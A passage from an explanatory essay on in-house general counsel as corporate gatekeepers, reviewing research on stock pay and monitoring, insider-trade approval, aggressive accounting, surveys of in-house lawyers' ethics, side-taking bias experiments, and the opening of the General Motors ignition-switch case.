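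Four fifths is still a rough estimate. In the strictest test, the effect on securities fraud was significant only at the 10% level, the loosest of the usual standards, and the effect on lawsuits in general was not significant. Going by the standard errors, the true loss could be anywhere from none of the benefit to more than all of it. Part of the measured gap comes from the comparison group, lawyers from law firms, among whom larger stock packages went with slightly fewer fraud suits. That pattern could be chance, but if stock made these lawyers guard against fraud more carefully, the estimate overstates how much it distracted the others.

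The reassuring result on compliance is also better supported for insider trading than for accounting cases. The insider trading estimate is precise enough to make a large harmful effect unlikely, but the accounting estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as big as the one on securities fraud.

If stock pay draws lawyers away from monitoring, they should spend more time on other work. Companies that gave more stock to lawyers hired from other companies later spent about 5% more on buildings and equipment. Where the lawyers got at least some stock, research spending was nearly 8% higher and companies were more likely to file patents. Morse and colleagues think such lawyers help by working out who would be liable for a new product, such as a self-driving car, before the company commits to it. They warn that these results are less precise than the ones on fraud. An 8% rise in research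 spending is also a lot to attribute to one lawyer's pay, and innovative companies may just prefer that kind of lawyer.

### The power to refuse a trade

Time matters less when a guardian has one specific decision to make. Jagolinzer, Larcker and Taylor (2011), in *Corporate Governance and the Information Content of Insider Trades*, studied what happens when executives need the general counsel's approval to trade their own company's shares. About 80% of the companies in the sample required this approval.

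After adjusting for risk, insiders beat the market by 0.03% a day where trades did not need the general counsel's approval and lost 0.01% a day where they did. The difference adds up to 7.2% over the 180 days after a trade. Insiders' buying also predicted later earnings surprises, but only when the general counsel had not approved the trades, which suggests that approval kept insiders from using inside information.

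Most companies also restrict trading for a period around announcements, on average 48 days in this sample. Yet 24% of insider trades happened during those periods anyway, and they were especially profitable, earning 0.06% a day. The ones that the general counsel had approved earned nothing extra. The restricted periods therefore seem to have done little unless someone had to approve or reject each trade.

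Jagolinzer and colleagues checked whether well-behaved companies were more likely to adopt the rule, and found instead that companies where insiders had more private information to exploit were more likely to require approval. Insider profits at companies with the rule had also not been lower in earlier years. A company might still have tightened other controls at the same time, but this is some of the better evidence that a general counsel can restrain other executives. It also agrees with what Morse and colleagues found about compliance. Both results concern work that the general counsel has to sign off on, and where her mistakes are easy to trace to her.

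### Legal but aggressive

Other studies make senior general counsel look worse. Hopkins, Maydew and Venkatachalam (2015), in *Corporate General Counsel and Financial Reporting Quality*, also studied general counsel who were among their companies' five best-paid officers. They treated that rank as a sign that pay might have compromised the lawyer, whereas Morse and colleagues treat it as a sign that she has enough standing to guard the company.

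Hopkins and colleagues found evidence for both views. Companies with highly paid general counsel had lower-quality financial reports and more aggressive accounting, including for the litigation reserve, the money a company sets aside for lawsuits it expects to lose, which depends heavily on legal judgment. Yet the same lawyers helped keep their companies within the accounting rules. The researchers conclude that these lawyers tolerate moderately aggressive accounting but stop it before it breaks securities law and endangers their own position.

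*The Role of General Counsels in the Implementation of Changes in Accounting* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) shows how this can work in practice. Company accounts depend on estimates, such as how long equipment will last, and companies may revise those estimates. Suppose a company is about to report earnings of 99 cents a share when analysts expect a dollar. If it decides that its delivery trucks will last six years instead of five, it can spread their cost over more years and report $1.01. This is legal if the company can justify the change, and a senior lawyer can help it do so.

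Yu and colleagues examined 84,638 quarterly results from 2006 to 2022. Companies with a general counsel among their five best-paid executives did not revise accounting estimates significantly more often than other companies. But when earnings would otherwise have narrowly missed the analysts' forecast, these companies were more likely than others to make a revision that raised profits. An honest correction should make earnings a better guide to future cash flow. Such revisions did so at other companies, but made earnings a worse guide at companies with a top-paid general counsel.

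The pattern was weaker where more analysts followed the company, where the auditor specialized in the industry, and where the company had a stronger culture of integrity. It came from companies whose general counsel was not also a board member or corporate secretary. Yu and colleagues suggest that lawyers with more formal monitoring duties are more sensitive to the risks. Another possible explanation is that companies that take governance seriously give their lawyers those duties.

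The wider literature has conflicting results on several outcomes:

- On hidden bad news, Al Mamun, Balachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Are Corporate General Counsels in Top Management Effective Monitors?*, found that companies with a general counsel in top management had a lower risk of sudden share price crashes, which tend to happen when a company has been storing up bad news. These companies also gave investors relatively more negative guidance. The effect was stronger when the general counsel sat on the board.
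- On tax, Abernathy, Kubick and Masli (2016), whom Yu and colleagues cite, found more aggressive tax planning at companies with a general counsel in top management.
- On credit and investor risk, Yu and colleagues' review includes Ham and Koharki (2016), who found that credit risk rose after companies promoted their general counsel, and Chen, Ke and Wang (2024), who found that investors demanded higher returns from companies with senior general counsel.
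- On audits, the same review cites one study in which auditors charged such companies less and another in which they charged more.

Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate breaking the rules from using them aggressively. Kim (2021) reviews the research in *Do Lawyers Make Good Gatekeepers?* and judges the evidence complex and mixed, but thinks that on balance general counsel are effective though conflicted gatekeepers. They seem willing to stop serious illegality, but they tolerate a good deal of aggressive and perhaps unethical conduct. By Heineman's standard that is half a success, because they seem to ask "is it legal?" much more reliably than "is it right?".

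The distinction does not explain everything. The two audit studies contradict each other, and holding back bad news can be legal or illegal depending on the news.

### Who hires a lawyer, and when

Companies that hire an executive lawyer tend to have had more trouble beforehand. Before Morse and colleagues did any matching, 3.5% of the hiring companies had an SEC accounting case in the year before the hire, compared with 2.0% of companies that had no executive lawyer. For securities fraud, the figures were 5.7% and 2.7%. Companies often improve after a bad period whether or not they hire anyone, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the lawyer's effect.

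Matching should remove this problem, and it did for accounting cases, which had rates of 3.3% and 3.4% in the two groups. For securities fraud a gap remained, with 5.4% of the hiring companies affected compared with 4.0% of the others. The gap was small enough to be chance, but chance gaps tend to close by themselves, and closing this one would account for about 1.4 of the 1.7 points a year that Morse and colleagues credit to the lawyer. The compliance result is therefore considerably more reliable than the monitoring result. If the lawyer's true effect on securities fraud is smaller than 1.7 points, stock pay also has less benefit to cancel, and the four fifths figure is even less reliable.

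Morse and colleagues argue that selection probably makes executive lawyers look less effective than they are, since a company may hire one because it expects trouble. They also looked for simultaneous improvements, such as more independent boards, and found none. Both points are somewhat persuasive.

Their definition of an executive lawyer has the opposite effect, though, because it includes only those who stayed for at least three years. It excludes a lawyer who, in her first year, resigned over a fraud or lost her job when one came to light. Leaving out the hires that ended badly makes the remaining ones look better.

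### Breaches that nobody recorded

Counts of enforcement cases and lawsuits include only the wrongdoing somebody discovered and pursued. *Why Don't General Counsels Stop Corporate Crime?* (Avci and Seyhun, 2016) cites an estimate by Dyck, Morse and Zingales that one in seven large listed US companies was engaged in fraud between 1996 and 2004. In the data Morse and colleagues used, securities fraud suits cover only 2.9% of company-years. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest most fraud stays hidden.

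A lawyer can therefore lower the recorded rate of fraud without preventing any. Suppose 14 companies in 100 commit fraud and outsiders catch a quarter of them, which puts 3.5 cases on record. That number falls to 1.75 if lawyers prevent half of the fraud, but it also falls to 1.75 if they prevent none and halve the chance of getting caught. A diligent lawyer could even raise the recorded rate by finding and reporting old misconduct.

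This worry is a real one because defending the company is part of a general counsel's job. Hsu and Liu (2024), in *Does the presence of a general counsel in top management affect securities*, found that between 2003 and 2014, companies with a general counsel in top management faced fewer securities class actions. When shareholders did sue these companies, share prices reacted less negatively, cases were shorter and more likely to be dismissed, and settlements were smaller. Hsu and Liu take this as evidence of effective monitoring, but one would expect the same results if general counsel were good at defending their companies.

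The point about dismissals affects how to interpret the 32% reduction in monitoring breaches. Morse and colleagues excluded dismissed suits from their measure of securities fraud, and lawsuits that ended without a payment from their general measure. This is reasonable, since many such suits are frivolous, but it means that a lawyer who wins more dismissals will appear to have prevented more wrongdoing. The bank's general counsel who described persuading regulators that an apparent violation was not one would have improved his bank's compliance record in a similar way.

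As a partial check, the 2015 draft by Morse and colleagues used a score that estimates from a company's accounts how likely it is to be misstating them, whether or not anyone has noticed. On that measure, stock pay cancelled only 12% to 19% of the improvement that came with an executive lawyer. Stock pay may do less damage than the lawsuits suggest, or the score may miss the kinds of misconduct that busy lawyers neglect, since it covers only accounting.

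Avci and Seyhun studied 131 companies that paid at least $25 million to settle securities fraud suits between 1996 and 2014, to find out what their general counsel had known. They reasoned that if executives had hidden the fraud from the general counsel, the lawyers would have had no special reason to sell shares while it was going on. General counsel sold 91% more shares during the period of the alleged fraud than in an equally long period before it, and roughly halved their selling afterward. Their trades during the alleged fraud beat the market by 17.7% over the following 250 days, compared with 21.9% for top executives' trades. Avci and Seyhun conclude that the general counsel knew about the wrongdoing and acted together with the other executives.

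That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The period of an alleged fraud ends when the bad news comes out and the share price falls, so anyone who sells during it appears to have timed the sale well, even a lawyer who knows nothing. Share prices had also risen about 40% more than the market before the general counsel sold, which is reason enough to sell for someone who receives much of their pay in stock. Their sales took about four months to become profitable, while other executives' sales were profitable immediately. The heavy selling is nearly as consistent with ignorance of the fraud as with knowledge of it. Avci and Seyhun also point out that their sample contains only companies that ended up in such suits, so it cannot show how much fraud general counsel prevented elsewhere.

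### A distortion, or what the owners wanted?

Even if stock pay does reduce monitoring, shareholders might still accept the tradeoff. The average settlement among Avci and Seyhun's large cases was about $174 million, so a 1.3-point rise in the yearly chance of paying that much has an expected cost of about $2.3 million a year. If the lawyer's extra hours help launch a product worth $50 million, the company gains more than it loses.

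The sum changes if it includes everyone's losses. In large cases, the typical settlement covers about 1.1% of the estimated damages, so the same 1.3 points would represent around $200 million a year in expected damages. Much of this money passes from investors who bought at an inflated price to the investors who sold to them, so shareholders as a group lose far less than $200 million, although those who bought at the wrong time lose a great deal.

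Morse and colleagues lean toward the view that companies are knowingly paying for legal expertise in strategy, although they accept that a critic like Coffee could fairly call the result a distortion. In Holmström and Milgrom's theory, an employer who cares about a task that is hard to measure should weaken the rewards for tasks that compete with it. This suggests that a board that gives its general counsel a lot of stock either does not care much about monitoring or has not considered that the stock may discourage it.

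*Are internal watchdogs more like bloodhounds or poodles*, a Queen's School of Business research brief on an early version of the work, describes two possibilities. Some boards may want a gatekeeper only as a "totem" and not mind if she does little monitoring. More likely, according to the brief, boards believe recruiters who tell them that an executive lawyer will provide both strategy and monitoring, and they set the pay accordingly. In that case the owners get less monitoring than they think they paid for. A less innocent explanation is that the contract reflects what the chief executive wants, since chief executives influence their general counsel's pay, as Hsu and Liu note.

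Whether the owners could fix the problem depends on why the lawyer fails to stop the fraud, and counts of lawsuits do not show the reason. Morse and colleagues interpret their result to mean that she is too busy with patents to notice it. If so, the company could hire her a deputy to do the monitoring. But a lawyer with a large stock package might also notice the fraud and say nothing, or persuade herself that it was not fraud, and a deputy who reported to her would not help much with that.

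## How does wanting to be helpful change a lawyer's judgement?

Researchers have tried to learn what general counsel are thinking when they let a fraud pass. Some have asked in-house lawyers how they see their job. Psychologists have assigned people to one side of a dispute and measured the effect on their opinions.

Richard Moorhead, Steven Vaughan and Cristina Godinho interviewed 67 in-house lawyers and senior compliance staff and surveyed 400 in-house lawyers, all in England and Wales. The Practice's *The Tournament of Influence* (2019), an article by Moorhead and Vaughan, summarizes the results. General counsel made up 27% of the sample, and 42% held other senior legal posts. A quarter of those surveyed worked in the public sector and 7% for charities, according to Legal Futures' *Major study*, so the results describe in-house lawyers in general, not only those at companies.

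### Five views of the job

The survey measured how strongly each lawyer held five views of the role, which the researchers call orientations:

- *Commercial*: the lawyer adds value, advises on business as well as law, and cares whether the organization succeeds.
- *Ethical*: the lawyer advises on what is right as well as what is legal, and takes the lead when the law is unclear.
- *Independent*: the lawyer's judgment is her own, and other people can see that it is.
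- *Exploiting uncertainty*: the lawyer looks for loopholes and helps the business benefit from unclear law.
- *Neutral adviser*: the lawyer advises and the organization decides.

Most lawyers held several of these views at once. The commercial view had the most support, followed by the ethical and independent views, with the neutral adviser view somewhat behind. Lawyers were divided only on exploiting uncertainty. In The In-House Lawyer, Moorhead reports that about a third considered it part of their job, a third did not, and a third were unsure. Nelson and Nielsen left open whether cops, counsel and entrepreneurs are different people or roles that one lawyer can play. This survey suggests that most lawyers can play all three.

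The answers to some of the blunter questions were as follows:

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Achieving what the organization wants has to be the lawyer's main priority | 65% |
| Lawyers should identify loopholes that benefit the business | 36% |
| An emphasis on commercial awareness sometimes inhibits the lawyer's role | 30% |
| When commercial desirability and legal judgment are in tension, commercial desirability matters more | 12% |
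| Lawyers should avoid saying no, even when they have no lawful alternative to suggest | 9% |

The 65% may sound worse than it is, because a lawyer can make the organization's wishes her main priority and still refuse to break the law for it. But the professional rules in England and Wales put the rule of law and the administration of justice above the client's interests, and Moorhead and Vaughan say in-house lawyers often believe the client's interests come first.

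The 9% is harder to excuse. These lawyers, about 36 of them, would try not to refuse an unlawful plan that has no lawful version. With 400 answers, the true share could easily be 6% or 12%, even if the respondents were typical. They may not have been, since several organizations helped distribute the survey and answering was optional.

The 30% is close to the 31% of lawyers in Nelson and Nielsen's study who said that marketing their services affected their advice. The questions were different and the American sample was tiny, so the match is probably a coincidence. Still, in both studies, conducted in different countries about two decades apart, a sizable minority of in-house lawyers admitted that the partner role sometimes interferes with the rest of the job.

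### Loopholes and blind spots

The researchers could not observe how 400 lawyers behaved, so they used two questionnaires that psychologists had already validated as indicators of how ethically people are inclined to behave. *Mapping the moral compass*, the full survey report, defines *moral attentiveness* as how far people notice moral problems and treat them as such. A lawyer with low attentiveness might not see that a sales letter is misleading. The report defines *moral disengagement* as how readily people can behave unethically without feeling distressed about it. A lawyer with high disengagement could know the letter is misleading and approve it without distress.

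The clearest warning sign was a willingness to exploit legal uncertainty. Lawyers who saw this as part of their job were on average less ethically inclined, and Moorhead and Vaughan infer that they are probably more willing to lie and cheat. Lawyers strongly committed to independence and ethics did better.

Commercial orientation had mixed effects. Moorhead says it was unproblematic up to a point, and even the most ethically inclined lawyers tended to consider it the strongest part of their role. Too much of it, however, was associated with blind spots. Legal Futures' *In-house lawyers' ethics* quotes the survey report's starker conclusion that the more commercially minded a lawyer was, the less likely they were to see problems as moral ones.

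Moorhead illustrates a blind spot with a fictionalized version of a true story. A lawyer at a bank proposes a cheaper way to recover debts: sending customers more formal-looking letters with a different letterhead. Her boss asks about risks. She has checked the law on business names and found no problem, so the bank goes ahead, and the legal team gets a bigger bonus. Two years later, a newspaper reports that banks are chasing customers through fake law firms. Both lawyers had considered whether the letters broke a particular rule without asking what a frightened customer would think they were.

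Too much commercial spirit seems mostly to make a lawyer less likely to notice a problem. A lawyer who is enthusiastic about loopholes seems more to be less willing to object to one, which may be why that enthusiasm is the worse sign. A commercially minded lawyer can rescue a deal by finding terms that are clearly lawful, as the general counsel did with the cap on damages in the hospital contract. A lawyer who exploits uncertainty treats the lack of a clear prohibition as permission, and can do so again wherever the law is vague.

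However, part of this result may reflect overlap between the two measures. Someone who agrees that lawyers should exploit loopholes is expressing a relaxed attitude to rules, and a questionnaire on moral disengagement measures similar attitudes. The two scores would therefore be correlated even if views on loopholes had no effect on how lawyers behave at work. The survey also took place at only one time, so it can't show whether the job made these lawyers less scrupulous or attracted people who were already less scrupulous.

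The researchers also sorted their lawyers into groups. Legal Futures reports that 12% were "champions," who were under significant ethical pressure but saw the moral issues and dealt with them. Champions were twice as likely to work in public service as in business. A similarly sized group, the "comfortably numb," were the worst at spotting moral issues. Most of the sample were "coasters," who either were not tested by their work or did not test themselves. This makes it hard to predict who will hold firm, because most guardians have a clean record but have never been seriously tested.

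### The tournament of influence

Moorhead and colleagues call the competition for standing inside an organization a "tournament of influence." This competition never ends, since each answer a lawyer gives also shows a colleague how useful she is and affects whether that colleague will return. Lawyers start at a disadvantage because they are known for blocking deals, so they work to appear helpful. Moorhead and Vaughan think that a lawyer often needs influence and allies in other departments before she can stand up to her employer when it matters.

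They also found that one terror among in-house lawyers was that colleagues would consider them difficult and stop seeking advice they should get. This is the argument from access again, felt as a worry. It is reasonable, since people do avoid unhelpful lawyers, but a lawyer feels it every time she thinks about objecting, including when she should object.

Pressure is common but far from universal. About 40% of the lawyers said their organizations at least sometimes asked them to advise on legally or ethically debatable actions, and about 10% said this happened frequently. Almost half reported that their organizations had acted against legal advice on important matters, so a lawyer could face the consequences of objecting without changing the decision. One interviewee described "shouty man syndrome," in which an angry colleague insists that something is urgent and the lawyer defaults to being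 helpful, even though that is the wrong answer in the long term.

The survey is the work of one research team, but there is a little other evidence to check it against. Vaughan's *Lawyers as agents of the rule of law* compares it with reviews by the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales. In the survey, 32% said their employers had asked them to advise on something that made them ethically uncomfortable. In the regulator's reviews, 10% of in-house lawyers said their regulatory duties had given way to the organization's priorities, and 5% reported explicit pressure to suppress information. The lower numbers are about what one would expect, because people have good reason to understate such things to their own regulator.

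Most interviewees said they would refuse a plainly illegal order and accept the consequences, including dismissal. But few refusals involve anything so plain, and a lawyer has several ways of never reaching the word "no":

- She can choose the question. In the hospital case, "Does the contract let the customer cancel for a refund?" has the reassuring answer that it does not. "Has anyone promised the customer a refund?" has a different one.
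- She can choose the facts. If she describes the head of sales' email as an early negotiating message, the legal test becomes easier to pass.
- She can mention her reservation without pressing it. A sentence in paragraph nine of a memo proves later that she raised the point, and nobody has to do anything about it now.

Moorhead and Vaughan give three motives for this kind of avoidance. The lawyer may judge the risk tolerable, save her influence for a more important dispute, or want to protect her reputation for being useful. The first two are respectable, and a lawyer acting on the third will usually believe she is acting on one of them. Her colleagues can't tell which motive she acted on, because the memo looks the same in each case.

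### One opinion, two reports

Moorhead and Vaughan work through an imaginary case about a ride-hailing company called Hike. The chief executive wants to stop government officials from booking rides through Hike's app, which would make it harder for the regulator to check whether the company obeys the law. The in-house lawyer finds that the plan fits the definition of a serious crime, perverting the course of justice, although no court has decided a similar case. She puts the chance that a prosecution would succeed at 51 to 49. But a prosecution is not very likely, and regulators have recently tended not to take on popular companies that fight back.

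The chief executive wants a report that skips the detail and tells the board, yes or no, whether the company is acting within the law, or he asks only about "clear legal barriers." The lawyer can write either of two reports. The conclusions in the last row of this table follow Moorhead and Vaughan's example, and the other wording is invented.

| What the lawyer found | A report that warns | A report that helps |
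|---|---|---|
| A prosecution would succeed 51 times in 100 | A court would more likely than not convict | The legal position is unclear |
| No court has decided a similar case | We have no precedent to protect us | No court has ruled against this |
| Regulators have recently avoided such fights | They could still threaten our operating license | Enforcement is unlikely |
| Conclusion | The plan is extremely risky and could lead to prosecution | There are no insuperable legal barriers, and it is reasonable to go ahead |

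The first three entries in the right-hand column are true, but a director who reads them won't learn that the company's own lawyer thinks the plan is slightly more likely to be a crime than not. The conclusion is more misleading, since few directors would call it reasonable to proceed if they knew the odds. But each step toward it is small, and much of the change came from the chief executive's narrow question, before the lawyer wrote anything. The lawyer's legal opinion hasn't changed, and a director who thought to ask what odds the lawyer would give could still learn it.

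The helpful report does the most damage when it factors in the odds of enforcement. If prosecutors would bring a case only one time in 20, a 51% chance of conviction falls to about 2.6% (0.05 × 0.51), which sounds like an ordinary business risk. Schaefer (2019), in *Behavioral Legal Ethics Lessons for Corporate Counsel*, says that a US lawyer should not do this calculation for a client, but should explain the liability that would follow if the authorities detected the conduct. By that standard, the report should give the 51% figure.

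Suppose instead that the lawyer reports her estimate honestly, but a wish to please has lowered it by five points without her knowing. If the true chance of illegality were 90%, she would say 85% and give the same advice. At Hike, she would say 46% instead of 51%, and so judge a probably criminal plan to be probably lawful. A bias too small to notice does its harm on close calls, and a lawyer who looks for legal uncertainty to exploit will face many of them. This is another reason to worry more about enthusiasm for loopholes than about commercial spirit.

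### Getting comfortable

Several of Moorhead's interviewees described their work as getting "comfortable" with a risk, and were vague about which lines they would never cross. The legal scholar Donald Langevoort had already used the word for this habit in *Getting (Too) Comfortable* (2011), which examines in-house lawyers in light of the financial crisis. He considers motivated inference, the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants, and asks which habits of mind help a lawyer rise in a competitive company such as a financial services firm.

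Promotions may leave a company with lawyers who underestimate legal risk, even if no lawyer's judgement changes. Suppose a bank has ten honest lawyers, five who tend to underestimate legal risk and five who tend to overestimate it. Managers bring their deals to the optimists, who therefore close more deals and win more promotions. After some years the optimists run the department. Nelson and Nielsen's Attorney X, who gave "empowering" advice, had the sort of reputation that would help a lawyer win promotion at this bank.

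Langevoort (2019), in *Gatekeepers, Cultural Captives, or Knaves?*, describes how a lawyer's awareness might change over time. At first she doesn't notice the ethical side of a problem. Then warning signs appear, and she plays them down. By the time she understands, she is already involved, and a cover-up may follow. In the hospital case, the general counsel might not wonder at first whether the sales team has promised anything outside the contract. When somebody mentions a refund, she takes it for loose talk. By the time she reads the email, the company has announced its quarterly revenue, and reporting the problem would mean explaining why she didn't ask earlier.

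The slippery slope is central to this account. A person who has justified one small compromise judges the next one against it rather than against where she started. Suppose a lawyer will accept any deal that is at most five percentage points more likely to be illegal than the last one she approved. If her first deal has a 10% chance of being illegal, she could approve one with a 50% chance eight deals later. A lawyer from another department who saw only that last deal would compare it with the original 10% and be appalled.

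Langevoort cites a study by Catherine Schrand and Sarah Zechman that found this pattern in companies in trouble with the SEC. Accounting choices that were aggressive but plausible at first gradually became misreporting, and overconfident executives were more likely to take the first steps. This is good evidence that small steps can lead to misconduct, though the people taking them were chief executives and chief financial officers, not lawyers. It fits the earlier finding that highly paid general counsel tolerate aggressive accounting, and suggests that their tolerance is riskier than it seemed, since some of the companies that broke the rules had begun by stretching them.

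Lawyers have reasons of their own to let their standards slip. Their duties to the public are vague and compete with loyalty and confidentiality. They like to be seen as problem-solvers, and Langevoort points to research showing that people cheat more readily to benefit someone they care about than to benefit themselves. Because the authorities detect little wrongdoing, lawyers who take risks usually get away with it, become successful, and attract imitators.

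Later studies have cast doubt on two of the psychological findings he draws on, though the slippery slope argument doesn't depend on either. He argues that resisting temptation uses up mental energy, so tired lawyers are more likely to give in. But in 2016, 23 laboratories tested the underlying theory of "ego depletion" on more than 2,000 people and found almost no effect. He also describes a 2014 experiment in which bankers cheated more after researchers reminded them of their profession, and says he knows of no equivalent for lawyers. A later attempt to replicate it with bankers in the Middle East and Asia-Pacific did not find the effect.

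Langevoort worries that his view may be naive. He mentions interviews by Vaughan and Emma Oakley with solicitors at elite London firms, who said they would never enable anything unlawful but showed strikingly little interest in ethics beyond that. In another study, sales managers who had falsified performance figures said openly that they knew it was wrong. Perhaps many lawyers who go along with misconduct have no blind spot and just don't care very much. Langevoort concedes that laboratory experiments are poor at distinguishing blind spots from indifference, and that wrongdoers who explain themselves afterward may not remember what they were thinking, or may not want to.

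Which explanation is right matters in practice, because a second reader with no stake in the deal would help more if the lawyer has a blind spot than if the lawyer is indifferent.

### Employee, agent and teammate

In *The Banality of Fraud* (2005), Sung Hui Kim, a law professor and former in-house lawyer, contrasts two explanations for why lawyers acquiesce in fraud. The "venality hypothesis" is that they are greedy, while the "banality hypothesis," which she prefers, is that they are ordinary people whose situation leads them to make bad judgments. Kim describes the inside lawyer as an employee who is used to obeying, a faithful agent who adopts her principal's aims, and a team member who doesn't want to be the one who disagrees.

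The evidence on obedience comes mostly from Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, which Schaefer applies to corporate lawyers. An experimenter in a lab coat told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, increasing in strength, for wrong answers. Of 40 volunteers, 26 continued to the highest level, 450 volts. Milgram also described the setup to 110 other people, and all of them predicted they would stop before the end. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger repeated the experiment, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and found that 70% of people were willing to go on.

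That comparison with the 110 predictions is probably the most useful part for companies. Most of Moorhead's interviewees said they would refuse a plainly illegal order, and Milgram's result is a reason not to rely on such statements. But a general counsel knows the law better than the chief executive does, has time to think, and can go to the board. Milgram's volunteers had none of these advantages, and they had no career at stake.

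Schaefer cites Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, which asked people to say which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but the others in the room, who were working for Asch, all gave the same wrong one. The real subjects agreed with them 36.8% of the time. Psychologists have repeated this experiment many times in many countries. Asch also found that a single ally who gave the right answer cut the errors to about a quarter. This agrees with what Moorhead and Vaughan heard about building alliances before saying no. It suggests that when a general counsel faces a room of executives who have all agreed on a plan, winning over one of them may help her more than finding a better argument.

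The pull on the faithful agent is subtler, because nobody has to pressure her. Kim (2011), in *Naked Self-Interest?*, argues that lawyers come to share their clients' opinions by acting on them. Her main explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they act against their beliefs, which they can relieve by changing those beliefs. She cites a 1965 study in which about half of the subjects agreed to eat a fried grasshopper. When the experimenter had been pleasant, subjects could tell themselves they had done a nice man a favor, and only 5% moved toward liking grasshoppers. When he had been unpleasant, they had no such excuse, and 55% moved toward liking them.

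Acting a part has a similar effect. Students who had to think up arguments for drafting college students into the army came to agree with them more than students who only heard or recited them. Heavy smokers who acted out being diagnosed with lung cancer later smoked 10.5 fewer cigarettes a day than smokers who had listened to recordings of the scene, and the difference was still there six months later. Kim thinks that lawyers do something comparable whenever they negotiate, write letters or lobby in a client's name, and that doing it in public makes the new opinions harder to disown.

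A large replication in 2024 supports the finding that matters most for lawyers, that arguing for a side seems to change people's opinions. In the study, 39 laboratories had nearly 5,000 people write essays, some of them against their own views. People who argued against their own view moved toward the position they had defended. Psychologists are less sure why this happens. Dissonance theory predicts that those who felt free to refuse would change their minds more, but they didn't.

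Kim's evidence on real lawyers comes from Robert Nelson's 1985 study of 224 lawyers at four large Chicago law firms. On general social questions, they were more liberal than the businesspeople they represented. But when Nelson asked what they would change about the law in their own field, 80.2% of the changes they suggested would have helped their clients. Lawyers who acted for lenders or for management, for example, favored the side they represented. They may also have chosen fields that suited their opinions, or seen first-hand which rules work badly. They worked in firms with many clients, so an in-house lawyer, who has only one, should if anything be more inclined to take the client's side.

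### Assigning the side at random

All the evidence from working lawyers has the same weakness, which is that people choose their jobs. An in-house lawyer who agrees with her company may have agreed with it before she joined. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning people to sides at random and giving everyone the same file.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from case files. They misled some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. The experts scored each offender on two standard scales for the risk of reoffending, and those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The gap was as large as 0.85 standard deviations. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen prosecution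 expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if sides made no difference.

The gap was larger on the scale that left more to the expert's judgment than on the one that relied more on facts such as age and past convictions. One would expect this from Hike, where the vagueness of the law gives the lawyer room to be helpful. Some of the same researchers had earlier found a similar gap between opposing experts in real hearings in Texas, which gives some reassurance that the experiment is realistic, although it is not an independent replication.

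David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger came closest to testing lawyers' defense that a professional can argue for a client without believing the argument. *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices* (2020) reports ten experiments with 3,104 people, most of whom were not lawyers. Giving people an incentive to argue for someone was enough to change what they believed about that person's character and guilt and the punishment they deserved. This happened even when the experimenters paid them to hold accurate beliefs, and professional lawyers were affected too. The effect is unlikely to be a fluke, because it appeared repeatedly across the ten experiments and the researchers registered their plans for six of them in advance, but all the evidence comes from one team.

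Auditors are supposed to be neutral, so they are a harder test than advocates. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman asked people to value a company for sale while playing the buyer, the seller, or an auditor for one of them. The auditors' valuations leaned toward their own client. Their private valuations leaned the same way, even though the experimenters rewarded accuracy, which suggests that they believed what they said. An early account of this research by Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore, *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), put the private valuations of the sellers' auditors 30% above those of the buyers' auditors.

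Those participants acted as auditors for only an hour or so, but the 2002 account also describes a study of 139 working auditors from one of the largest accounting firms. Judging five ambiguous cases, they were 30% more likely to approve a company's accounts when they imagined that the company had hired them than when they imagined working for an outside investor. This difference appeared despite their training, and even though the client was imaginary and had never paid them.

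The study closest to the partner role is about internal auditors, who check their employer's accounts and controls and increasingly advise management. In *The New Role of the Internal Auditor* (2000), Richard Brody and Jordan Lowe asked internal auditors to act as consultants on a planned acquisition. The auditors' judgments favored their company, whether it was the buyer or the seller. In 2004, Sunita Ahlawat and Lowe compared in-house internal auditors with staff from outside firms doing the same work. Both groups favored the company they were serving, but the outsiders did so less, so being an employee explained only part of the bias.

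All four lines of research find that people's honest opinions shift toward the side they are on, and that this happens to professionals too. This strongly supports one part of the case against the partner role, the claim that a lawyer can lose her objectivity without deciding to give it up. Warning her to be objective or rewarding her for accuracy probably won't fix this.

The experiments are weaker evidence of how much damage the drift does at a company. They lasted hours at most, whereas a general counsel works with the same executives for years. That might strengthen her loyalty, but she also has colleagues who check her work, and she may have to defend an opinion in court long after the deal has closed. Participants in the experiments rarely faced either.

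The experimenters also changed whose side people were on, but a general counsel is on the company's side whether she spends her week closing deals or investigating complaints. Even a strict guardian who never helps with a contract draws a salary from the company and may still want it to win. None of these experiments tested the effect of the partner role itself. To do that, researchers would have to give the same doubtful contract to two groups of in-house lawyers, one of which had helped negotiate it, and compare how many in each group reported the problem.

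## How have in-house guardians failed or held firm in known cases?

Unlike the experiments, company scandals involve lawyers who have served the same executives for years, with careers at stake and outsiders getting hurt. They are harder to interpret, because several things usually go wrong at once. One way to separate the causes is to imagine a stricter lawyer in the same job who has never tried to be useful to the business. If she would have known as much and spoken up sooner, the real lawyer's closeness to the business is a plausible cause. If she too would have lacked the necessary facts, or the power to act on them, the cause is probably something else.

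### General Motors: four warnings

In 2002 an engineer at General Motors (GM) approved an ignition switch that turned too easily. A driver's knee against the key could shut off the engine and cut power to the airbags. GM put the switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other models, and didn't recall them until 2014. In a 2015 agreement with prosecutors, announced in the Justice Department's *Manhattan US Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, the company admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to the safety regulator and had misled consumers. It forfeited $900 million. By then GM had acknowledged 15 deaths, while the compensation fund it set up accepted 124 death claims.

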